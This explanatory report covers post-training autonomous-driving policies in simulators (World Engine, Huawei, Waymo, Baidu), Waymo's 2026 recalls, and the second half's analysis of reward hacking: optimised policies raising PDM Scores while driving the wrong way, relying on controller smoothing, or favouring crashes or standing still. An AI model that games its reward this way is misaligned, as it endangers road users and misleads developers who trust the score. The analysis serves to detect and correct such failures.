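The checks on the generated traffic rule out scenarios where a collision is already unavoidable at the start or a vehicle leaves the road. They are weaker than the solvability tests in the previous section because they don't require that at least one driver could get through the scenario.

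The training objective is

maximise E[ R − λ × Σₜ KL( π(·|oₜ) ‖ π_ref(·|oₜ) ) ]

where R is the total reward of a run, oₜ the observation at time t, π the policy under training and π_ref the original one. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the new action probabilities are from the old ones, and λ sets the price of moving away.

Suppose that λ is 0.1 and that the original policy brakes for the stopping car with a probability of 10%. Raising this to 90% gives a divergence of 1.76 and therefore a penalty of 0.18 points. If braking scores 0.79 and not braking scores 0, the expected reward rises by 0.63, which is more than the penalty. On an empty road, the same change would incur the same penalty without raising the expected reward. The penalty also helps the policy transfer to the road, because the original policy learned from real images and the new one can depart from it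 only where the simulated reward is large enough. But it offers little protection against a simulator error that gives a dangerous action a high reward.

The reward has the same form as the PDM Score, but with a time-to-collision threshold of 1.0 seconds instead of 0.9. Li and colleagues found that weighting progress and time-to-collision equally helped avoid two degenerate policies, one that stops indefinitely and one that speeds through near misses. Post-training took 11 hours, compared with 179 hours for the original training.

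### What each part of World Engine contributed

The researchers tested the policies on 288 failure-prone scenes from recordings held out of training. In closed-loop simulation, a run succeeds if the ego vehicle drives for four seconds without colliding or leaving the road. Progress is measured relative to the human driver's. The open-loop columns give the ordinary PDM Score on common scenes and on the rare, failure-prone ones.

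| Post-training | Open-loop, common | Open-loop, rare | Closed-loop success | Progress | Closed-loop PDMS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 85.64 | 47.14 | 73.66% | 46.71 | 60.98 |
| Imitation on rare recordings | 87.50 | 52.55 | 74.51% | 47.59 | 61.87 |
| Reinforcement learning on common recordings | 87.69 | 49.36 | 69.63% | 51.02 | 60.21 |
| Reinforcement learning on rare recordings | 88.51 | 59.20 | 73.35% | 51.86 | 62.78 |
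| Synthetic replays of rare scenes | 82.61 | 62.69 | 87.20% | 32.49 | 63.22 |
| Driving in rare scenes, without generated traffic | 88.53 | 61.88 | 77.96% | 56.74 | 67.33 |
| Full World Engine | 88.95 | 59.83 | 88.89% | 47.66 | 70.12 |

Reinforcement learning on rare recordings raised the open-loop score on rare scenes by 12 points but did not change closed-loop success, so the gain did not carry over even from one simulated test to another. A likely reason is that the policy learned to plan better from the recorded positions but not to recover better from positions it reached by itself.

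The policy trained on synthetic replays, where traffic doesn't respond to the ego vehicle, succeeded in 87% of closed-loop runs but made 30% less progress than the base model. Its score on common scenes also fell by 3 points. A developer who looked only at the success rate would have thought the policy almost as good as the full system.

Adding generated traffic to the rebuilt scenes raised success by 11 points but reduced progress by 9 points, so some of the safety gain came from slower driving. Compared with the base model, however, the full system's success rate was 15 points higher at about the same progress.

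With 288 scenes, the standard error of that 15-point difference is about 3 points, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance in which scenes were chosen. The full system and the synthetic replays differ by only about five scenes. Each row of the table also covers only one trained policy, and another training run might have changed any of these figures.

The policy's success rate fell by 4 points after reinforcement learning on common recordings. This suggests that not just any change to the policy would appear to help on these scenes, even though baseline models tend to fail on them.

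The diffusion model supplied the varied traffic in training, while the test traffic followed the Intelligent Driver Model, so the gain held under one change in how other drivers behave. The renderer and the vehicle model stayed the same, and the final score uses nearly the same formula as the reward. The experiment therefore tests the policy on new scenes in the same simulator, but doesn't test how it handles the differences in images and vehicle dynamics between the simulator and the road.

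Li and colleagues also compare post-training with collecting more recordings. The post-trained model, which started from 50,000 scenes, did better than a model that had learned from all 103,000. They estimate that matching its closed-loop result by imitation alone would take about ten times as much data, though they give the figure as 14 times on their project page. Both estimates come from extending a curve beyond the data used to fit it. The curve is already flattening, so a small error in its slope would change the multiple a great deal.

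### Huawei's production system

The base model for the production experiment was trained on about 80,000 hours of driving in more than 100 Chinese cities. It is part of Advanced Driving System, which Huawei sells as driver assistance and which is in more than a million vehicles. For post-training, the team mixed 1 million generated clips with 5 million clips of ordinary driving, a much larger share of ordinary data than in the half-and-half split discussed earlier.

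The team then tested both versions in Huawei's closed-loop simulation, running the software on the same on-board computer as in the cars. Each scenario lasted about 20 seconds, and together they made up more than 60 hours, or roughly 3,000 km, of eventful driving.

| Test scenarios | Number | Event | Change after post-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rare interactions | 1,206 | Collisions with pedestrians and cyclists | −15.8% |
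| | | Collisions at intersections | −24.1% |
| Rare cut-ins | 643 | Collisions | −45.5% |
| | | Low time-to-collision | −13.4% |
| Common driving | 10,986 | Collisions with moving road users | −13.2% |
| | | Collisions with static objects | −20.0% |

All six figures improved, and the results for common driving show no sign of forgetting. The size of each effect is less certain, because percentages alone don't show how many collisions they are based on. A fall from 11 collisions to 6 and a fall from 110 to 60 are both 45.5% reductions, but the first could easily be chance, while the second would be strong evidence.

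The project page gives 45.5% as the reduction in the collision rate, but that figure applies only to cut-ins. If cut-ins caused a tenth of all collisions in ordinary traffic and all other collisions fell by 13.2%, the total would fall by about 16%. Estimating the change in failure probability requires each collision type's share in ordinary traffic, which a test set of selected scenarios doesn't provide.

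### Two hundred kilometres in Shanghai

A road test covers all four gaps at once, because the images, car, other drivers and frequency of hazards are all real. Li and colleagues drove a production car, the AITO M9, on two routes in Shanghai, covering about 65 km of urban motorway and elevated road twice by day and about 70 km of city streets once by night. The post-trained model completed these 200 km without an intervention by the safety driver, while the base model needed one intervention.

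That intervention came when a car in the next lane began to merge in front of the ego vehicle. The base model did not respond and even tried to accelerate, so the other driver had to abandon the lane change. In a similar situation, the post-trained model detected the car early and adjusted its speed. Post-training had helped most with this kind of hazard in simulation, so the incident fits the claim that the gain transfers to the road.

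As statistical evidence, however, it is worth almost nothing. If interventions occur independently at an average rate of r per kilometre, the chance of seeing none in 200 km is

P(no interventions) = e^(−200r)

The chance of zero interventions in 200 km is 5% when r = 3.0/200 = 0.015 per km. Zero interventions in 200 km is therefore compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true rate as high as one every 67 km. The same method puts the base model's rate between one every 42 km and one every 3,900 km, with 95% confidence in each limit. The two ranges overlap almost entirely.

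If the models were equally good and drove the same distance, each intervention would have a 50% chance of occurring with the base model. Even five interventions with the base model and none with the other would happen by chance 1 time in 32.

The team would have to drive much further to find out whether post-training reduces interventions on the road. Suppose the base model's true rate is one intervention every 200 km and post-training cuts that rate by 45.5%. A test with an 80% chance of detecting the difference would take about 9,000 km with each model. Crashes are far rarer than interventions, so a test that counted crashes would take even more driving.

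The base and post-trained models also drove in different traffic. Li and colleagues note that the interactions on the road could not have been in the training data, because nobody can reproduce them exactly, and they count this as a genuine test of how the model handles new situations. For the same reason, though, the post-trained model never faced the cut-in that the base model failed to handle. The team also could not check every test route against the 80,000 hours of training data, so the streets may have appeared in it, a general problem with held-out testing.

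### The limits that the developers report

Li and colleagues name several weaknesses that directly affect transfer to the road. The first step can find only failures that occur in the recordings, so training can't include an unusual road layout or a kind of behaviour that no vehicle recorded, however many variations the later steps produce.

The rendered images are good near the recorded path and deteriorate as the ego vehicle moves away from it. This is a problem for reinforcement learning, which improves the policy by having it try actions the recording vehicle didn't take. If the best response to the braking car is to change lanes, the policy has to learn this from images rendered several metres to the side of the recorded path, where they are least reliable. It might learn to react to visual flaws that don't exist on the road.

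The traffic model doesn't capture all real interactions well, especially those with pedestrians and cyclists. Collisions with these groups fell by 15.8% in Huawei's simulation, one of the smaller improvements. Poor modelling may be the reason, but pedestrians may also be harder to avoid. The researchers wrote the reward by hand, and they say it may not capture every nuance of how people prefer to drive.

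The team validated only one round of post-training. When they tried several rounds with the research model, which has 58 million parameters, the policy tended to become unstable. They suspect that a model this small can't learn new corrections without disrupting existing skills, and leave open whether larger models or stronger restraints would solve the problem. This matters because the case for training on simulated failures usually assumes that developers can repeat the cycle. Luo and colleagues, whose pedestrian experiments appeared earlier, completed several rounds with larger models, but they rejected any version that did worse on a development set.

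### Generated worlds at Waymo and Baidu

In February 2026, Alphabet's robotaxi company Waymo introduced the Waymo World Model, which generates camera images and lidar data (laser measurements of distance) for scenes that its cars may never have recorded (Waymo, 2026). Waymo adapted it from Genie 3, a general Google DeepMind model trained on a large and varied set of videos. Engineers can change a scene with text, by moving other road users, or by steering the ego vehicle along a different route. Published examples include a tornado, an elephant, a truck facing the wrong way, and a flooded residential street.

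Waymo states that the generated scenes stay realistic on routes where Gaussian splatting breaks down, and shows clips to support this. If so, the model addresses the main weakness of World Engine's images. But a scene can look realistic even when events in it lead to the wrong outcomes. Nobody can compare a generated tornado with a recording of the same tornado, and the post gives no measurement of how well a car's performance in such scenes predicts its performance on the road.

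The company uses simulation for both training and testing. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes two loops:

- In the inner loop, the driving software learns by reinforcement learning in the simulator, with rewards and penalties for its actions.
- In the outer loop, a program called the Critic flags poor driving on real roads. Waymo generates better alternatives as training data, tests the result in the simulator, and releases it only after a separate safety review.

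It is less clear how much of the training uses worlds generated by the new model. Bloomberg Government's *Waymo Says Genie 3 Simulations Can Help Boost Robotaxi Rollout* (2026) presented them as places for the software to train, but Waymo's own announcement is mostly about simulating rare events and providing a more rigorous safety benchmark.

The driving software, the simulator and the Critic all derive from one model, which Waymo calls its Foundation Model. This saves work, but it could give all three the same flaw. If the shared model represented cones badly, the software might drive between them, the simulator might draw them wrongly and the Critic might not flag the error. Waymo has safeguards outside these three components, including data from its driverless fleet and a separate layer in the car that checks each planned path.

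In *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026), Waymo warns that driverless operation reveals new situations that people or simulations might "unconsciously smooth over". Waymo also reports that its cars have less than a tenth as many serious-injury crashes as human drivers. That figure covers the whole service, so it can't show how much of the safety came from training on simulated failures.

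Lucia (2026), in *Baidu Tests a New Way to Train Robotaxis*, reports that Baidu already uses a generated world, Apollo World, to test and validate its Apollo Go robotaxi service. The headline mentions training, but the company's statements in the article concern testing, and its chief architect, Liang Wang, calls the system an "examiner". In Apollo World, other road users react to the ego vehicle, simulated camera and lidar data feed back into the driving software, and a test can cover a complete trip.

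Simulation is meant to reduce road testing. According to Gasgoo's *Is the World Model the Next Big Test for Level 4* (2026), Baidu drives each new version of its software more than 700,000 km on average with a safety operator, and releases it to passengers only if no dangerous situation occurs. By the calculation used for Shanghai, zero events in 700,000 km rules out a rate above one every 234,000 km, at 95% confidence. This upper limit is 3,500 times lower than the one 200 km without an event would give. Baidu could save money by replacing part of this distance with simulation, but it would then have less road data to check the simulation against.

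### What simulation missed in the 2026 Waymo recalls

Recalls are a different kind of evidence, because they document failures that remained after training and testing. When Waymo recalls its cars, it reports a safety defect to the US regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), and changes the software or the rules for where the cars may drive, without sending the cars back to a factory.

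In its account of the May recall, in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), Waymo reports that on 20 April an empty car on a road with a 40 mph limit came to a flooded section that it could not safely cross. The car detected the water and slowed down, but drove on. The recall covered 3,791 vehicles. On the same day, Waymo began keeping its cars away from fast roads at times and places with a higher risk of flooding, while it developed a permanent remedy.

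Ten weeks earlier, Waymo had published a simulated street under flood water, so its simulator could produce floods. That doesn't mean that it had tested this situation. The published scene was a suburban cul-de-sac, and the defect concerned faster roads. Waymo left the field for the cause empty, and several explanations fit the event:

- The tests may have contained too few floods on fast roads.
- The simulated car may have driven through the water without losing control.
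- The scoring may not have treated entering the water as a failure.
- Developers may have known of the weakness and thought it too rare to matter.

The PDM Score illustrates the scoring explanation because it has no term for water. A car that drives smoothly into a flood hits nothing, stays in the drivable area and makes full progress, so it scores 1. A car that stops gently at the edge makes no progress and scores about 0.58. Waymo's Critic covers many more aspects of driving than this formula, so the example shows only how such a failure could go undetected even in a simulator that renders the water perfectly.

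The June recall covered 3,871 vehicles and concerned freeway construction zones. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo lists six events in Phoenix in April, five of them on one day, in which cars drove past ramp closure signs. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into closed lanes. Waymo attributes this to the software prioritising the avoidance of other hazards too highly, failing to recognise the construction zone, or both. It again left the cause field empty. Even a full description of the driving error would not explain why earlier tests had failed to prevent it.

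The clustering of events also affects risk estimates. All the cars run similar software, so a road closure that one car handles badly will probably cause problems for the next. Seven events on one day may therefore reflect a single weakness. A simulator that draws each scenario independently can estimate the average number of failures correctly and still underestimate how often many cars fail together.

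A developer can narrow down the explanation by rebuilding the event in the simulator and running the old software on it. If the simulated car also drives between the cones, the simulator can reproduce the failure, and either the search missed the scenario or the result was scored as acceptable. If the simulated car stays out of the cones, the simulator's images, dynamics or traffic behaviour probably differ from those on the road. More variations of the same scenario would help in the first case but might only hide the problem in the second.

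Waymo's responses combine two ways to lower the failure probability. Keeping cars away from flood-prone roads means they encounter floods less often, but it doesn't change how they drive when they meet one. The June remedy also changed how the cars drive. They recognize construction zones better, give higher priority to avoiding them, and slow down when they detect that they may be inside one. Freeway service began to resume on 25 June, and every driverless car had the new software by 29 June.

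The problem returned between 1 October and 6 November, when eight cars entered closed freeway lanes, according to Tiền Phong's *Taxi không người lái lại mắc 2 lỗi an toàn lớn*, a Vietnamese newspaper report on the recall documents. Waymo then tightened its limits on where the cars could drive, but three more entered closed lanes on 9 November. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* reports that California barred the cars from its freeways and that Waymo stopped freeway service throughout the country. The company said that none of these events caused a collision or injury. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) puts the number of recalled vehicles at 4,488, the entire driverless fleet.

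The later failures are closer to a test of transfer than the original ones were, because Waymo had already tried to correct the behaviour. Waymo says it tests improvements in its simulator before releasing them. If it did so here, the remedy passed those tests despite leaving a serious weakness. The remedy may still have helped, since the cars may have entered closed lanes less often per mile than before, or the autumn closures may have differed from those in spring. Deciding between these possibilities would require knowing how many closures the cars encountered before and after the change.

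NHTSA is asking a similar question about school buses. According to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*, it opened an inquiry in November into whether an earlier software update had fixed the problem. Most of the incidents in which cars passed stopped buses happened after Waymo said all affected vehicles had the update. Waymo replied that it had received no citations since March.

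The second November recall followed a collision in May at an intersection where a police officer was directing traffic. The car recognised the officer's signal and stopped. Passing vehicles then hid the officer, and once the way ahead looked clear, the car drove off without permission and collided with another vehicle. A simulated run that ended a few seconds after the car stopped would have counted as a success, even with perfect images and realistic traffic. World Engine's research test lasts four seconds, so it could not have detected a failure that develops while the car waits.

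## What goes wrong when a simulator score is optimised

A simulator score that ranks existing policies correctly can still mislead developers once they train on it, because training produces policies that drive differently from the ones used to check the score. Training can leave old weaknesses in place, as in Waymo's recalls, and can also create new ones by reinforcing behaviour that raises the score without making the car safer. A more realistic simulator prevents only some of these new weaknesses.

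### Goodhart's law and its four variants

A proxy score, such as the PDM Score or an estimated failure probability, stands in for real driving safety. Goodhart's law is popularly stated as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) quotes this form and distinguishes a weak law, under which optimising the measure further is useless for the true goal, from a strong law, under which it harms that goal. Which one applies depends on how the gap between score and goal is distributed. If very large gaps are not too rare, the highest scores tend to come from large gaps rather than good performance. By this reasoning, a driving score that is slightly wrong in every scene is less dangerous to train on than one that is right almost everywhere but badly wrong in a few situations.

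Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, describe four ways in which score and goal come apart.

Regressional Goodhart comes from noise. A measured score is the true value plus an error, so a developer who picks the best score also picks a favourable error. Suppose 20 versions of a policy all have a true failure probability of 1 in 1,000, and a developer tests each in 10,000 runs. The average version fails 10 times, but the best of the 20 typically fails about 5 times, so reporting its result would understate the risk by about half.

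In extremal Goodhart, optimisation leads to situations where the usual relation between score and goal no longer holds. A vehicle model that leaves out tyre grip is accurate enough for a mild swerve, but a policy that trains on increasingly close calls learns to swerve harder, until it reaches manoeuvres in which real tyres would slide. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares the problem to extrapolating beyond the data, and notes that it is harder to anticipate than the effect of noise because the relation changes sharply.

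Causal Goodhart occurs when a score and a goal are correlated but raising the score does not advance the goal. Attentive drivers seldom need to brake hard, and they also crash less, so smooth driving is correlated with safety in recordings. A policy rewarded for avoiding hard braking may brake gently when a child runs into the road.

Adversarial Goodhart involves a second party with its own aims. If a carmaker pays a supplier according to a benchmark score, the supplier can tune its policy to the benchmark's public test scenes. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), a paper on language models, uses the term for a model that actively manipulates its own score, and describes the models in its experiments as not capable enough to do so. The driving failures below can occur without any such strategy, as long as an optimiser keeps whatever scores well.

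### Behaviour that the score leaves out

The most detailed evidence on driving comes from Zhu, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *When the Score Becomes the Target*, who compared published policies before and after optimisation. They write the score as a chain of four steps:

score = G( h( m( T(u) ) ) )

Here u is the plan that the policy outputs, and T turns it into motion using a simulated controller and vehicle. m measures the motion, h converts each measurement into a subscore, and G combines the subscores. A difference between two plans can fail to affect the score because T removes it before the measurement, h assigns both plans the same subscore, or G gives it no weight.

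Driving direction, for example, has no weight in the PDM Score, even though NAVSIM calculates whether the ego drives against the traffic. To test this, the team shifted route-following paths sideways by 1.75 or 3.5 m without changing their speed. They kept 42 pairs in which the original and the wrong-way path both passed the collision and road checks, made nearly the same progress, and had the same time-to-collision and comfort scores. The wrong-way paths travelled 8.80 m on average against the traffic, yet the mean scores differed by only 0.00002 on a scale from 0 to 1. When the team recalculated the score with direction as a multiplier, the wrong-way paths scored 0.80 lower.

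The experiment shows that the score can't detect wrong-way driving, but not that optimised policies drive the wrong way more often. To test that, Zhu and colleagues compared imitation-trained policies with the same policies after reinforcement learning, on about 12,000 test scenes.

| Policy | PDM Score | Direction compliance |
|---|---|---|
| ReCogDrive, small | 0.863 → 0.905 | 0.980 → 0.967 |
| ReCogDrive, large | 0.869 → 0.903 | 0.980 → 0.974 |
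| DiffusionDrive, version 1 → 2 | 0.881 → 0.909 | 0.981 → 0.968 |
| Qwen-Drive | 0.879 → 0.905 | 0.987 → 0.985 |
| NoRD | 0.738 → 0.846 | 0.946 → 0.963 |

All five policies have a higher PDM Score after reinforcement learning, but three have clearly lower direction compliance. The change for Qwen-Drive could be due to chance. For the small ReCogDrive model, the decline is equivalent to a full violation in another 1.3% of scenes. Compliance also fell, from 0.993 to 0.982, under a newer version of the check that leaves out intersections, so turns at junctions don't explain the decline.

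NoRD improved on both measures. Its imitation-trained version was much weaker, so it had more room to improve in every respect. Training on a score that leaves out a behaviour can make that behaviour worse, but does not necessarily do so.

Selecting plans by their predicted score can also cause the decline, without any training. TOAD, a search procedure, leaves the policy's parameters unchanged and uses the cross-entropy method to look for plans with a higher predicted PDM Score. After one round of search on a set of difficult scenes, the plan with the highest prediction gained 0.008 in the official score, but direction compliance fell from 0.94 to 0.91.

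### Differences hidden by thresholds

The comfort term is pass or fail, and Zhu and colleagues found only 410 failures in 291,504 evaluations (0.14%), so nearly every plan receives the same comfort points. They also examined DiffusionDrive version 2, which generates 800 candidate paths per scene. In 274 of 450 difficult scenes, several candidates tied for the highest PDM Score, with an average of 147 paths per tie. Optimising the score does not favour the gentler of these paths, although their peak sideways acceleration ranged from about 1 m/s² (an ordinary curve) to more than 6 m/s² (a violent swerve).

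Optimisation can change how a policy drives without changing the subscore, as long as the driving stays within the passing range. The Plan-R1 policy's closed-loop score on nuPlan recordings rose from 0.855 to 0.889 after reinforcement learning. Its average peak jerk along the direction of travel also rose by 18%, from 0.77 to 0.90 m/s³, but the comfort term did not measurably change. Both jerk values are far below NAVSIM's limit of about 4 m/s³, so the increase is evidence that the score is coarse, not that the driving is dangerous.

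Hidden differences matter more for time-to-collision, which is also scored as pass or fail against a threshold. In the braking car example, every starting gap above 30.8 m passes, so following at 50 m earns no more safety points than following at 31 m. A policy that also earns points for progress therefore has no reason to keep the larger gap. With the weaker real brakes of the earlier example, the ego stops with 15 m to spare if it starts 50 m behind the lead car, but hits it at about 6 m/s if it starts 31 m behind.

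### Plans that the controller smooths

NAVSIM scores the simulated car's motion as it follows the plan, not the plan itself. A controller called a linear quadratic regulator steers and accelerates the car to keep it close to the plan without abrupt commands. After reinforcement learning, the average peak acceleration in the small ReCogDrive model's plans rose from 1.14 to 2.84 m/s². In the simulated motion it rose only from 0.88 to 1.20 m/s², so most of the added harshness was absent from the motion that NAVSIM scored.

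Zhu and colleagues tested how much of a plan the controller hides by editing the plans. A plan consists of eight positions half a second apart, and the edit replaced each position between the first and the last with an average:

new pᵢ = (pᵢ₋₁ + pᵢ + pᵢ₊₁) / 3

For DiffusionDrive version 2, this removed 70% to 74% of the zigzag in heading and moved positions by about 0.4 m, but the mean PDM Score changed by less than 0.01. In one scene, a visibly oscillating plan scored 0.979, above the 0.878 for the human driver's path. For Qwen-Drive, the team kept each path and evened out the speed along it. The largest planned change in speed fell by almost half, but the score changed by 0.0002.

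The benchmark could be defended on the grounds that real cars have controllers too, and passengers won't feel the zigzag if the production car smooths the plan in the same way. Zhu and colleagues agree that a controller that makes a planner work well is not a flaw in itself. This defence depends on whether the improvement persists when the car's controller differs from the benchmark's.

### The same policies with a different controller

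To test this, the team ran policies in closed loop on the 288 failure-prone scenes from World Engine's tests. Each policy made a new plan every half second for four seconds, while other road users repeated their recorded movements. In one condition, the tracking controller and a bicycle model executed the plans. In the other, direct playback, the simulator moved the car to the position that the plan specified for half a second later. World Engine's published simulator uses playback by default. The scenes, scoring, random seeds and each policy's first plan were the same in both conditions.

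| Policy | Tracking controller | Change | Direct playback | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReCogDrive, small | 0.580 → 0.798 | +0.218 | 0.688 → 0.452 | −0.236 |
| ReCogDrive, large | 0.628 → 0.786 | +0.158 | 0.690 → 0.490 | −0.200 |
| Qwen-Drive | 0.697 → 0.834 | +0.136 | 0.787 → 0.398 | −0.388 |
| NoRD | 0.462 → 0.648 | +0.186 | 0.516 → 0.672 | +0.156 |
| TOAD | 0.843 → 0.916 | +0.073 | 0.761 → 0.854 | +0.093 |

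Reinforcement learning improves both ReCogDrive models and Qwen-Drive when they are tested with the tracking controller, but makes them worse when they are tested with playback. With the tracking controller, Qwen-Drive left the road in 66 scenes before reinforcement learning and 27 after it. With playback, the number rose from 26 to 111. A developer's decision to release the new version would therefore depend on which test they used.

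The problem builds up as the policy replans. When the car followed Qwen-Drive's first plan to the end without replanning, switching from the controller to playback lowered the optimised policy's score by only 0.005. In an earlier set of playback runs with replanning, 83% of the optimised policy's plans included a slowdown between half a second and one second ahead, but each new plan tended to start fast again and postpone it. The planned speed for the same moment was on average 2.2 m/s higher in a new plan than in the one before it, compared with 0.6 m/s higher under the tracking controller. In one scene, the car accelerated from 4.9 to 17.1 m/s within four seconds and left the road at a junction. The PDM Score that the policies were meant to improve evaluates one plan at a time, so it doesn't penalise a policy for repeatedly postponing a slowdown.

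Playback and the controller are both simulations, and playback can move the vehicle in ways that no steering or engine could, so the losses may be larger than they would be on the road. However, playback isn't simply a harder test, because the imitation-trained versions of the three policies whose results reversed scored better with it than with the controller. One possible explanation, according to Zhu and colleagues, is that training came to rely on the controller's smoothing, but they don't claim that it did. Their simulations are short, the traffic doesn't react, and their error estimates cover variation between scenes but not between training runs.

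NoRD and TOAD improved under both conditions, so the gains from optimising a score don't always depend on the controller. NoRD picks its plans from a fixed set derived from human driving. TOAD penalises discomfort and large departures from the policy's original proposals. The gains may have held because of these constraints, but nobody has repeated the test without them.

### Rewards that favour a crash or a stationary car

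Simple arithmetic can reveal flaws in some rewards. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, reviewed 19 publications on reinforcement learning for driving. For nine of the rewards, they could compare a trip that ends in a crash halfway with leaving the car parked. Seven of the nine gave the trip that crashed a higher score. This happens when the points for distance covered outweigh the penalty for the collision.

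They then calculated how many crashes each reward tolerates before parking becomes the better choice. Suppose a successful 10 km trip earns 10 points, a crash halfway earns 5 − 20 = −15, and a parked car earns 0. If p is the share of trips that succeed, driving and parking are equally good when

10p − 15(1 − p) = 0

which gives p = 0.6. Under this reward, driving beats parking as long as fewer than four trips in ten end in a crash. Counting the half-length trips, that is one crash every 20 km. By this test, none of the nine published rewards demanded safer driving than that of a drunk 16- or 17-year-old in the United States. The strictest would have accepted about 2,000 times as many crashes. One of the nine came from a racing game, for which road standards are unfair.

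The PDM Score passes the simpler test of scoring a crash (0) below standing still (0.58). But a small gain in progress can still offset too many crashes. Raising progress by one percentage point in every scene adds 5/12 × 0.01 = 0.0042 to the mean score. If a crash lowers a scene's score from 0.95 to 0, that gain offsets one extra crash in about every 230 four-second scenes, or one every 15 minutes of driving.

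One argument for small penalties is that, at the start of training, large ones can teach a policy not to move. Knox and colleagues reply that developers can start with a small penalty and raise it during training until it matches the risk they would accept on the road.

Training can produce a car that stands still even when driving would earn more reward. In *CaRL*, Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues (2025) studied Roach, a widely used policy for the CARLA simulator. At every step, its reward gives points for matching the speed, position and orientation set by hand-written rules. The target speed at a red light is zero, so a waiting car keeps earning points. In some training runs, the policy learned to wait through the short green phase for the next red one. When the researchers used four times as much data per update, which usually makes learning more stable, training got stuck on policies that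 did not drive at all on many routes, and the driving score fell from 34 to 2 out of 100. They call these outcomes local minima, meaning that a better policy exists but small updates don't lead to it.

Their own reward pays only for progress along the route:

reward per step = share of the route covered × penalty factors − T

The penalty factors are below 1 when, for example, the car is speeding. A collision ends the run and subtracts T = 1. A stationary car earns nothing, and a whole route is worth at most 100 points. With the larger amount of data per update, this reward led to a driving score of 38. With longer training and some further changes, the score reached 64.

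Yet this reward fails Knox and colleagues' test, because a crash halfway along the route scores up to 50 − 1 = 49 points, while a parked car scores 0. Completing the route without a crash still scores the most, so the reward can be a good training signal, but it would be a poor way to decide whether a policy is safe enough to drive at all.

The simulated cars around the ego vehicle can also score well for the wrong reason. In *Controllable Sim Agents via Behavior Latents*, Lu, Zhu and Wang (2026) built simulated drivers whose style an engineer can adjust, for example towards lower speed. Measured by the speed score alone, an early version responded to this setting about six times as strongly as the final one, because its drivers stalled. About 76% of the adjusted drivers were practically stationary at any moment, and average speed fell to 61% of the recorded average, compared with 95% in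 the final version. Lu and colleagues noticed the problem only because they also measured stalling and average speed. In a safety test, such traffic would make the ego vehicle look safer, since stalled cars never cut in.

These checks require human judgement. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) considers it impractical to check by hand whether a reward encourages unwanted behaviour in a domain as complex as driving. The review found no complete framework for validating rewards, and proposes generating critical scenarios automatically as a first step towards one. For instance, a search could look for two runs of the same scenario where the more dangerous one scores higher.

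### Bad reward, simulator error or estimator error

A high score for unsafe driving can have three different causes, and each needs a different repair.

| Cause | What is wrong | Example | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad reward | The formula rates bad driving highly | Wrong-way paths lose no points | People compare the runs with their scores |
| Simulator error | The run would go differently on the road | The simulated brakes are too strong | Repeat the run with another vehicle model or on a test track |
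| Estimator error | The number differs from what the simulator would return on average | The best of 20 equal versions seems twice as safe | Rerun the chosen version with new random numbers |

More simulation reduces only the estimator error. Better physics would not have lowered the score of the wrong-way paths, because the simulator already computed their routes correctly.

NAVSIM also contains a simple simulator error. One of its six comfort checks limits sideways acceleration, but the motion model always outputs zero for it, so no plan can fail the check, whatever the limit. A policy that corners too fast would lose no points on this check.

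Two of the causes apply to TOAD. It ranks plans by a learned prediction of the PDM Score, so a plan can rank first because its prediction is too high. On the full test set, the search changed the official score by only 0.001, which is indistinguishable from zero, although the starting score of 0.948 left little to gain. The fall in direction compliance has a separate cause, which is that the PDM Score does not measure direction, so even a perfect prediction of it would have ignored direction.

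The reversal under playback is harder to classify, because the developer has to measure the production car's controller first. If that controller tracks plans as NAVSIM's does, the error is in playback and the gain is real. If it follows abrupt plans more closely, the error is in NAVSIM and the gain may not carry over to the car.

### Richer scores

The obvious way to fix a bad reward is to add what it leaves out, as the newer EPDMS does with driving direction and lane keeping. When Zhu and colleagues rescored the existing plans with EPDMS, DiffusionDrive's gain shrank from 0.029 to 0.003, a gain small enough that it could be due to chance. The small ReCogDrive model's gain fell from 0.042 to 0.019.

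The official test for the newer score also makes each policy plan again from altered starting positions. In this test, the gains of both ReCogDrive models and Qwen-Drive disappeared, with changes between −0.008 and +0.003, while NoRD kept a gain of 0.079. One new check compares the motion from two successive plans. Qwen-Drive's result on this check fell from 0.81 to 0.34 on the original scenes after reinforcement learning, which is consistent with the repeated speed increases under playback. The test also replaces recorded camera images with rendered ones, so the richer formula may not be the only reason the gains disappeared.

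Including a behaviour in the score seems to protect it. When TOAD searched with a score that included direction compliance, compliance rose slightly, from 0.993 to 0.994. The two TOAD experiments also differed in other ways, so the comparison is only suggestive.

Grading comfort more finely has a limited effect. When Zhu and colleagues replaced the pass-or-fail comfort term with three continuous formulas, DiffusionDrive version 2 still kept 65% to 98% of its lead over version 1. The new formulas still evaluate the motion after the controller has smoothed it.

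A richer score also covers only the behaviours its designers thought of. Most policies in these comparisons had trained on the older score, so the new terms were an independent check. Once developers train on the new terms too, those terms will no longer be independent.

### Staying close to human driving

Another remedy is to limit how far optimisation can move the policy. World Engine's objective penalises changes in action probabilities, and NoRD chooses from a fixed set of paths, so it cannot produce new manoeuvres. If a score is reliable for ordinary driving, a policy that stays close to ordinary driving has fewer of the score's errors to exploit.

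However, the way closeness is measured matters. Qwen-Drive's reward included points for staying near the recorded path, but its gain still reversed. A car can follow the human's path with quite different timing. After reinforcement learning, the unevenness of Qwen-Drive's planned positions along the path doubled from 0.10 to 0.20 m, while the sideways unevenness rose only from 0.05 to 0.06 m.

*Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (Liu, Sun and Zheng, 2026) describes a broader measure from earlier work, called occupancy-regularised policy optimisation (ORPO). It compares how often the new policy and a reference policy reach each combination of situation and action, and penalises the difference. It would also detect a series of small changes that together take the car into an unfamiliar situation.

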